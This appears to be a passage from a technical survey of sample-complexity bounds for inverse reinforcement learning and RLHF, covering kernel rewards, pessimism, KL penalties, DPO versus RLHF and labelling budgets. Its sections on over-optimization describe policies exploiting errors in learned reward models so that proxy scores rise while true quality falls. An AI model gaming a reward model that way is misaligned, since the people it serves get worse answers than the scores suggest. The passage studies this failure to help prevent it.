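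The bound is even more pessimistic, because the error is proportional to e^H and shrinks at best as n^(−1/2), so keeping it constant requires n to grow as e^(2H). Each extra step multiplies the number of demonstrations by more than seven, and ten extra steps multiply it by nearly 500 million. Li, Yang and Wang leave open whether a better method or proof could reduce this growth. They note that, for rewards linear in d features, the bound nearly matches the one for a learner who observes numerical rewards, apart from the exponential factor and a factor for the number of actions.

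### Rates by eigenvalue decay

For kernel rewards, Li, Yang and Wang give explicit rates for a policy's performance rather than for the error in the estimated reward. They plan with the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty, and measure how much true reward the resulting policy loses compared with the best one. They assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so that the data cover what the best policy does.

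If the kernel has finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, or if they fall exponentially, the loss shrinks as n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. If they fall as j^(−b), the rate is n^(κ*−1/2), where

κ* = (d + 1)/(2(b + d)) + 1/(b(1 − 2τ) − 1).

Here d is the dimension of the state and action together. The number τ, between 0 and ½, limits how large the eigenfunctions can become, and τ = 0 means that a single constant bounds them all. With d = 2, τ = 0 and b = 10,

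κ* = 3/24 + 1/9 = 0.236,

so the loss falls as n^(−0.26). With b = 3, κ* is 3/10 + 1/2 = 0.8, and the bound grows as n^0.3 instead of shrinking.

| Eigenvalues (d = 2, τ = 0) | Bound on the policy's loss | Demonstrations needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | n^(−0.5) | 4 times |
| j^(−20) | n^(−0.38) | 6 times |
| j^(−10) | n^(−0.26) | 14 times |
| j^(−5) | n^(−0.04) | 270 million times |
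| j^(−3) | n^0.3 | No guarantee |

With τ = 0, the bound shrinks only if b is above 2 + √(2d + 3), which is 4.6 for d = 2 and 8.6 for d = 20. For a Matérn kernel with bounded eigenfunctions, the smoothness ν must then be above 3.6 for d = 2 and above 75 for d = 20.

Part of the problem comes from the proof, which uses an older bound on the information gain. The first term in κ* is half the exponent in that bound. Replacing the bound with the sharper growth rate n^(1/b) would improve the rate for b = 10 to n^(−0.34), if the rest of the argument stayed the same.

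The case b = 3 would still have no guarantee, because the algorithm is also part of the problem. The theorem sets the ridge penalty λ to grow as n^(2/(b−1)), apart from a logarithm. At b = 3 the penalty grows at least in proportion to n, so the shrinkage doesn't fade as demonstrations are added. In ordinary kernel regression with numerical scores, the appropriate penalty for b = 3 is of order n^(1/4), which gives a root-mean-square error of order n^(−3/8). An estimator with a weaker penalty might well converge for b = 3, but this theorem doesn't cover it.

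### Rates for smooth policies

Belomestny and colleagues (2025) get a better exponent by measuring error differently. They estimate the policy by maximum likelihood from a single trajectory of N steps, compute α log π̂, and remove the part that a function f could have produced. This removal is an orthogonal projection, which never increases distances, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in α log π̂.

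Suppose that the demonstrator's action values have s derivatives in a d-dimensional state. The squared error of the reward, averaged over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits, is then at most of order

(m/N)^(2s/(2s+d)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here m is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the current state no longer depends on the starting one. If m is 50, the bound treats 10,000 steps like 200 independent observations.

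Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent but without m. The bound holds even if the learner knows the function f that separates the true reward from α log π. The exponent is the classical one for estimating a smooth function, so once a convention fixes which reward to estimate, learning from behaviour has the same exponent as learning from numerical scores.

The upper bound assumes a finite set of actions, a known discount factor and temperature, and a trajectory that mixes at a uniform rate from any starting state. The range of action values within a state must be bounded, so that the demonstrator takes each action at least occasionally. The theorem uses sparse neural networks and assumes that training finds the best fit.

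The exact projection also requires the transition probabilities and the long-run distribution of states, which the learner doesn't normally know. Belomestny and colleagues therefore construct a version that needs only the trajectory. If the transition densities are also s times differentiable, approximating the transitions with p basis functions adds an error proportional to γ/(1 − γ) · p^(−s/d). At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 99, so learning from long-sighted demonstrators requires a much finer approximation.

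### Fast rates for linear rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the dimension of the state no longer affects the exponent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a method that chooses the weights θ to minimize

J(θ) − (average total reward of the demonstrations under θ).

J(θ) is the highest total reward, including the entropy bonus, that any policy can achieve under θ. The loss is the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of J(θ). Its gradient is the average feature total under the fitted policy minus the average in the demonstrations, so the two averages match at an unconstrained minimum. When transitions are deterministic, minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood. When they are random, the loss is still convex, but maximizing the likelihood is generally not a convex problem in θ,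 which is a reason to prefer this loss.

With n independent demonstrations, the squared error in θ and the excess KL divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and those of the learned policy both fall as 1/n. If transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the squared error is of order αd/n, and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. With random transitions the upper bound can be larger, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any efficient algorithm can close the gap. If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator, the estimate converges to the reward in the class that comes closest in KL divergence.

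The "fast" rate is for the squared error. Before squaring, it matches Li, Yang and Wang's rate for linear rewards, which is of order n^(−1/2) when the demonstrations cover every feature direction. The newer result improves on theirs because it doesn't assume that the demonstrator visits all states, and its bound has no explicit factor of e^H. Its proof uses a version of self-concordance, the property that also gives fast rates for comparisons.

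The theorem has four main requirements:

- The features are fixed in advance and finite in number, so the result does not cover kernel spaces.
- Every change in θ must change the policy, which assumes away the ambiguity in the two-room example.
- The learner must be able to compute the best policy for any θ, and so must know the environment or have a simulator.
- The number of demonstrations must exceed a threshold that rises as the loss becomes flatter.

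### Where the exponential factor goes

The exponential factor is missing from both recent results largely because of how they weight errors. For one decision between two actions, with α = 1 and 10,000 recorded choices, the estimated reward gap has a standard error of 0.12 when the true gap is 5, compared with 0.02 when it is zero.

Belomestny and colleagues weight the error for each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight errors in θ by the curvature of the loss. Both measures give rare actions little weight, and the typical error under either measure is 0.01 for each gap.

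This weighting is appropriate for imitation, since a policy that copies the demonstrator rarely takes those actions either. But a developer who wants to optimize the reward in a new environment needs the unweighted error, and converting to it reintroduces the curvature factor.

### Kernel rewards in mean-field games

Researchers have also studied inverse reinforcement learning with kernels for large populations. In a mean-field game, which models such a population, each person's reward depends on their own state and action and on how the population is distributed over the states. For example, a driver choosing between two roads cares about how congested each one is. In a stationary equilibrium, everyone's policy is optimal given the distribution, and following it leaves the distribution unchanged.

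Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, assume that the unknown reward lies in a kernel space. They look for the highest-entropy policy among those that reproduce the population's distribution and the demonstrators' average kernel features. This is a maximum-likelihood problem, which they solve by gradient ascent. They prove that the gradient goes to zero over the iterations if the steps are small enough.

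That theorem concerns computation, not sample size. It assumes the learner knows the population distribution and the average features exactly, as it would with infinitely many demonstrations. Anahtarci and colleagues leave finite-sample analysis to future work.

The experiment also leaves out sampling error. Simulated drivers choose between a main road and an alternative at four levels of congestion. They take the main road 85% of the time in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic. The kernel reward reproduced the policy with an error of 0.1%, compared with 11.6% for a linear reward. The linear reward predicted that drivers would take the main road 48% of the time in heavy traffic.

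The linear reward had no term for the interaction between congestion and route, so it could not represent a preference between routes that reverses with congestion. Anahtarci and colleagues acknowledge that adding such terms would have allowed a perfect fit. With the population distribution fixed, the reward is just eight numbers, one for each combination of congestion level and route. The comparison therefore shows that a flexible reward helps, but it is not evidence of how many demonstrations a kernel method needs.

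A rough calculation shows how different the two kinds of convergence are. Their run reached a gradient of length 0.001 after 10,000 iterations. Suppose instead that one had to estimate the average features from independent demonstrations, with their discount factor of 0.9. For a kernel with k(z, z) = 1, each demonstration's feature total has a norm of at most 10, so the average over m demonstrations has a root-mean-square error of at most 10/√m. With 10,000 demonstrations this bound is 0.1, a hundred times the final gradient. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take 100 million demonstrations.

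Alkır, Saldı and colleagues extend the method to people who care about their long-run average reward in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026). The usual argument that the value equations have a unique solution fails without discounting, so they restore it by assuming that all states and actions share some minimum probability of moving to the same next states. They also give an explicit convergence rate, showing that the smallest squared gradient over K iterations is at most of order 1/K.

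In Alkır and colleagues' example of consumers choosing between two providers, the constants imply that about 12 million iterations, starting from a reward of zero, are enough to guarantee a gradient of length 0.01. K is the number of updates run on a computer. They again assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' averages exactly.

The gradient can go to zero while the gaps between fitted rewards grow without limit. The consumers in that example always take the same action in a given state, but a softmax policy with finite rewards never gives an action a probability of exactly 1, so no finite reward reproduces their behaviour. The gaps also grow without limit when one fits a reward to a single comparison without a penalty on the norm.

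### What a demonstration and a comparison each reveal

For one decision between two actions, a demonstration and a Bradley-Terry comparison are the same kind of data. With more actions, a demonstration is like a label that picks the best option from a list. Such a label gives at most as much information as two comparisons when the options are equally good. But a long demonstration contains many of these choices, and nobody has to write questions to collect them.

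In tasks with several steps, a demonstrator's choice depends on action values, which include future rewards, while a comparison of two short recordings can depend only on the rewards within them. In the two-room example, labellers could compare a recording of someone staying in room 1 with one of someone leaving it. Under the first reward they would split evenly, and under the second 99.99% would prefer leaving. A few labels would therefore distinguish the two rewards, which no number of demonstrations in that flat can do. This works only if labellers judge just what happens in the recording. If they also consider where the person ends up, their answers reflect action values and again fail to distinguish the rewards.

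Demonstrations also contain little information about bad actions. Suppose three actions have rewards of 6, 1 and 0. With α = 1, the demonstrator chooses the best one 99.1% of the time. Estimating the gap between the other two with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 56,000 recorded choices, because the demonstrator rarely chooses either. If labellers compare those two actions directly, about 510 labels give the same precision. This difference grows as the demonstrator becomes more skilled, and a perfect demonstrator's choices show only which action is best.

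Demonstrations mostly cover good actions and situations that arise in practice. They can also reveal options the developer would not have thought to include in a comparison.

The logit model is harder to justify for text demonstrations. If writing an answer counts as one decision, the compatible rewards are α log π(y | x) + f(x), so how often people write an answer determines its reward. If people use one of two equally good phrasings ten times as often as the other, its reward is 2.3α higher. Labellers who compare the two directly can report that neither is better.

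## From an accurate reward to a good policy

Once a developer has an estimated reward r̂, the next step is to find a policy that scores well on it. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward r, and π̂ the policy with the highest estimated reward. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π* under r̂,

regret ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The regret is at most the amount by which r̂ underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Overrating is the bigger danger, because optimizing r̂ favours the answers it overrates.

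*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF therefore assumes that a reward model generalizes from the collected data to whatever the policy later produces. This is a strong assumption. Suppose labellers compare pairs of independent answers from a distribution μ, and the learned difference in reward within a pair has mean squared error E. If neither π* nor π̂ makes any answer more than M times as likely as μ does, the regret is at most √(2ME). With E = 0.01, this bound is 0.14 for M = 1 and 1.4 for M = 100. A policy that always gives one particular answer, which μ produces once in a million draws, has M = 1,000,000. The bound is then 141, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

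### One unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues show that the plain estimate fails in an example with four answers and a linear reward whose weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The learner is given that the weights sum to zero and that their vector has length at most 2.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Estimate after an unlucky label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
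| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the n labels, n − 1 compare A with B, and one compares B with C. The A-B labels determine the estimated weight on feature 2, but the estimated weight on feature 1 depends on the single B-C label. With probability 27%, the labeller prefers B to C even though B is worse. Raising the weight on feature 1 then always raises the likelihood, so the estimate is the largest allowed value, about 1.36 for large n. The policy then picks A and gets 1 less reward than it would from D.

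The expected regret tends to 0.27 as n grows, above the 0.1 in the theorem. But the badly estimated pair is only one of n, so at n = 10,000 it adds 0.0006 to the mean squared error on the compared pairs.

### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to score each policy by the lowest reward that the data still allow. For a single answer with features φ, this pessimistic score is

⟨θ̂, φ − v⟩ − f · √((φ − v)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − v)),

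where S is the covariance matrix of the compared feature differences and f is their bound on the estimation error, which shrinks as √(d/n). The vector v holds the features of some reference answer. Without v, the penalty could be infinite because of a feature that all answers share.

In the example, suppose C is the reference answer, n = 40,000 and f = 10/√n = 0.05, where the 10 is only for illustration. The square root is about 1 for D and about 200 for A and B. After the unlucky label, A scores 1.46 − 10 = −8.5, B scores −8.6, C scores 0 and D scores 0.05, so the pessimistic policy correctly picks D.

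The proof is short. With high probability, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy's true reward is then at least its own pessimistic score, which is at least that of π*. So the regret is at most the gap between the true reward of π* and its pessimistic score, or

2f · Λ, where Λ = √(uᵀS⁻¹u) and u = E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v.

The bound no longer contains the overrating term, so the data need to cover only the best policy well. If Λ stays bounded, the regret shrinks as √(d/n), however poorly the data cover everything else. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, once Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough, no method can guarantee a regret below order Λ√(d/n) over all problems with coverage number Λ. Raising Λ from 2 to 20 therefore means that guaranteeing the same regret takes 100 times as many labels.

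Pessimism is a disadvantage when the best answer is the poorly covered one. If A had been the best answer in the example, the pessimistic policy would still have avoided it, and more A-B labels wouldn't have changed that. There is also no direct way to compute the score for a neural network, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF serves a similar purpose.

### What a KL penalty changes

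With the penalty, the goal is to maximize E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Let π_β be the policy that does so for the true reward, and let π̂ now be the one that does so for r̂. The shortfall of π̂ on this objective is exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β). If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and labellers compare independent answers from π_ref, then

shortfall ≤ e^(1/β) · E/(4β),

where E is again the mean squared error of the learned gaps.

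This bound follows from two properties of the penalty. First, the objective is smooth around its maximum, so, as in Han, Goyal and Ma's analysis of which pairs to compare, the shortfall is at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance of r̂ − r under any policy on the path from π̂ to π_β. Second, every policy on that path has the form π_ref · exp(reward/β), rescaled to sum to one, so it makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as π_ref does. If r̂ is accurate on the reference model's answers, it is therefore also accurate on the trained policy's answers, with the variance of r̂ − r at most e^(1/β) times as large.

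Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the same bounded ratio to show that pessimism is unnecessary here. Their method is greedy in the sense that it takes r̂ as it is, with no penalty or bonus for uncertainty. For a finite list of N candidate rewards and a fixed dataset, the shortfall is at most ε with probability 1 − δ once the number of labels reaches

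(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · K · log(N/δ)/ε.

K measures how well the data cover pairs of answers from π_ref, and is 1 if both answers in each comparison come from π_ref. The number of preferences needed grows as 1/ε with a KL penalty and as 1/ε² without one.

They also study a greedy learner that collects labels as it goes. At each step it compares an answer from the current policy with one from π_ref, refits the reward and updates the policy. Its total shortfall over T steps grows only as log T, multiplied by e^(1/β) and the eluder dimension of the reward class. In simulations with six actions and β = 1, its total shortfall was slightly higher than that of methods with an uncertainty bonus but grew at about the same rate.

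Similar guarantees hold when no reward explains people's choices and the target is an equilibrium between two competing policies. These guarantees are the first with these rates in that setting, but at β = 1 the constant in the theorem's label count is about 800 times as large.

These results don't contradict the example with four answers, where K is infinite because nobody ever compares D. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the unlucky label still causes a shortfall of 0.60 for large n. A KL penalty reduces the coverage requirement to the reference policy's own answers but doesn't remove it.

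The faster rates also apply to a different target, the penalized objective, so they don't improve on the slower rates at the same task. If π_ref gives the best answer with probability p, the policy π_β can fall short of that answer's true reward by up to β · log(1/p). For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the shortfall is at most 0.14 at β = 0.01 and 1.4 at β = 0.1. A small β allows the policy to reach such answers, but it also makes e^(1/β) very large.

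### Low training error with high regret

The factor e^(1/β) relies on the learned reward staying between 0 and 1, and most reward models have no such limit. Suppose β is 0.1 and every answer to a prompt has a true reward of 1, except one bad answer that has a true reward of 0 and a probability of one in a million under π_ref. If the learned reward is correct everywhere else but assigns the bad answer 2.38, the KL-penalized policy produces the bad answer half the time, and its expected true reward falls by 0.5. The mean squared error of the learned gaps is only 0.00001. Capping the learned reward at 1 would prevent this.

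Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a fixed data distribution that covers every possible case, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training penalizes distance from a reference policy. How low the error must be therefore depends on the rarest answers the policy might come to prefer, which a test set drawn from the same source as the training data will hardly ever contain.

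### Over-optimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this failure in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They measured the distance from the starting policy as D = √KL. When they picked the best of many samples by the smaller model's score, the gold reward followed D(a − bD) for constants a and b, which peaks at D = a/(2b). Under reinforcement learning, it followed D(a − b log D). Larger datasets raised the gold reward that a policy could reach, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

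Aouad and colleagues' slow growth of √(log n) describes the peak of such curves, so it applies only if the developer knows when to stop. Newer experiments use the same set-up. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama varied the number of labels for a summarization task. Direct preference optimization (DPO) did better than training against a reward model when there were few labels, but worse when there were more. Each condition had only one run, so the crossover point is uncertain.

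DPO skips the reward model but still has this problem. Ackermann and colleagues found that its results got worse with longer training, and they stopped training after a third as many samples as they used for the standard method.

### Reward models that go stale

A policy in training drifts away from the answers on which the reward model learned. One remedy is to collect new comparisons between the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels and refit the reward model with importance weights. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the compared answers and πᵢ the current one, each comparison gets the weight

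w = πᵢ(y⁺ | x) πᵢ(y⁻ | x) / [π₁(y⁺ | x) π₁(y⁻ | x)].

The probability that a labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is the same under both policies, so it cancels. The weighted loss on old pairs has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on new pairs from πᵢ.

With unlimited data, the weights help only if the reward model can't represent the true reward. If it can, it converges to the correct reward gap on every pair that π₁ might produce, with or without weights. Otherwise, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the weights shift the fit towards the answers that the policy now gives.

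Weighting increases the variance of the fit. If no weight exceeds W, the excess loss of the weighted fit is at most of order W/√n, so the number of labels the bound requires for a given excess loss grows as W². Suppose the current policy makes each token of two 50-token answers 10% more likely. The weight of that pair is then about 13,800, and its square is about 190 million.

To keep the variance down, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language experiments, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. They also cap the weights and make two other changes: at each refit they reset the network that estimates future reward, and they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. An experiment with a one-billion-parameter model separates these changes:

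| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| With the reset only | 60.0% |
| With the new KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points were measured in single runs, and the win rate of standard training varied by 2.7 points (one standard deviation) across three runs in the main experiment. In that experiment, the full method won 73.6% of comparisons, against 62.9% for standard training. So the full method works, but because the weights are so close to 1, its success is weak evidence that importance weighting helps.

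### Reward first, or straight to the policy

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare RLHF with DPO for a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. The true reward lost, compared with the best policy π_opt, is at most of order:

| Method | Bound, up to coverage constants and logarithms |
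|---|---|
| RLHF | β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n) |
| DPO | β · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(βn) |

In this analysis, RLHF can set β to zero, but DPO can't, because the second term in its bound would become infinite. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which makes that term the same order. The comparison then depends on the reward and policy dimensions. With 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, DPO needs 100 times as many labels for the same bound.

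A policy often needs more features than a reward because it has to reproduce both the reference model's probabilities and people's preferences. In multi-step tasks, it must also account for where each action leads.

For a fixed β, DPO's estimation error falls as 1/n and RLHF's as n^(−1/2), and *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* concludes that DPO seems to do better when n is large. That advantage probably comes from the analysis rather than from DPO itself, because Wu and colleagues get the 1/n rate for a reward-first method on the KL-penalized objective. Both approaches can therefore benefit from the objective's smoothness.

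Nika and colleagues prove that if the true reward isn't linear, RLHF's bound contains a constant error that no amount of data removes. DPO's bound instead contains β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_β), where π_θ is the best policy in the class. They argue that lowering β can shrink this term. But the term equals how far π_θ falls short of π_β on the penalized objective. As β goes to zero, it approaches the gap in true reward between an optimal policy and the best policy in the class, so it vanishes only if the class contains nearly optimal policies.

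*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows which method performs best under each kind of misspecification, and includes online DPO, which compares the current policy's own answers. The earlier example with a short, a medium and a long answer, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, shows how the ranking of methods changes. Suppose β is 0.1, the reference policy is uniform, and there are unlimited labels, of which 90% compare short with medium, 5% medium with long and 5% short with long. A restricted reward model or policy can depend only on length, through a single weight.

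| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Unrestricted | Length only | 0.33 | 0.0007 | 0.33 |
| Length only | Unrestricted | 0.0007 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Length only | Length only | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.33 |

The entries are average true rewards. Most of the labels favour the longer answer, so any length-only model fit to them ends up giving the long answer almost every time. RLHF avoids this if its reward model is accurate, because it then searches the restricted policies for the best one. DPO avoids it if the policy is unrestricted. When both the reward model and the policy are restricted, only new comparisons help, because if the policy started to favour long answers, they would lose to medium ones in those comparisons.

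RLHF can also need fewer labels than DPO when neither model is too restricted. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs a problem in which the reward depends on only k of d features, and the error with n labels is of order (k log d)/n for RLHF and d/n for DPO. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, the numerators are 92 and 10,000. RLHF gets this saving only if the reward fit exploits the sparsity, because an ordinary fit of all d weights also has an error of order d/n.

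### Turning preferences into rewards for an existing algorithm

In tasks with many steps, the learner also has to discover where its actions lead. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that one can take an algorithm designed for numerical rewards and place an interface between it and the labellers. The interface keeps a set of rewards that are consistent with the labels so far. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory, the interface does one of two things:

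- If all rewards in the set nearly agree on the gap between this trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory, it returns that gap without asking anyone.
- Otherwise, it has people compare the two trajectories many times, converts the win rate into a gap through the inverse of σ, and removes rewards that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with true rewards, provided that it tolerates reward errors of up to some g. The number of comparisons is at most of order

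d_R²/(α²g²),

up to logarithms, where d_R is now the eluder dimension of the reward class and α the smallest slope of σ over the possible gaps. This count doesn't depend on how many trajectories the algorithm tries.

"No extra cost" therefore applies to the number of episodes in the environment, not to the number of comparisons people must label. Suppose a task has 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and people compare single actions. To find a policy within 1 of the best total reward, the bounds give about a million episodes and 2.6 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of the 2.6 billion comes from looseness in the proof. Comparing each of the 1,000 state-action pairs with a reference 510 times would take 510,000 labels and estimate every reward gap with a standard error of 0.1.

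Wang, Liu and Jin also prove that the reduction can't work without some knowledge of σ. Suppose one action always leads to outcome B, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. If people always pick the better outcome, we can learn from their choices that A beats B and B beats C, but not whether B is better than an even chance of A or C, which determines the best policy. Knowing σ solves this problem if its slope is above zero.

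### What the bounds can say about a labelling budget

The following factors multiply the number of labels in the theorems:

| Guarantee | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic policy, linear reward | 1/γ², where γ is the smallest slope of σ | 490 million for gaps of up to 10 |
| Greedy policy with a KL penalty | (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) | 120 at β = 1, and 79 billion at β = 0.1 |
| Importance-weighted reward model | W² | 190 million for the pair of 50-token answers |
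| Preference-to-reward interface | d_R²/α² | 26 million for the task with 100 states |

With a million candidate rewards, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the KL-penalized guarantee requires about 200,000 labels at β = 1 and 130 trillion at β = 0.1. Rescaling the reward model doesn't reduce these numbers, because β matters only relative to the range of the rewards. Ackermann and colleagues got useful policies from an ordinary dataset with β = 0.05, so the guarantee isn't a good basis for a labeling budget.

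The bounds are more useful for comparing two ways of using the same number of labels, because many of the constants then cancel. For a linear reward, a developer can compute Λ for a policy from the features alone, before collecting any labels. A set of pairs with half the Λ of another should need about a quarter as many labels. The theory also supports comparing answers from the KL penalty's reference model, and capping the learned reward at values that the data support.

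The bounds don't show when to stop optimizing, so some of the preference labels have to go to checking the trained policy. This check needs new comparisons rather than held-out pairs from the original dataset, because the error that matters is on answers the policy has only recently begun to give. With about 400 comparisons between answers from the trained policy and the starting model, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Doing this at five points during training takes 2,000 labels, which can also be used to train the next reward model.
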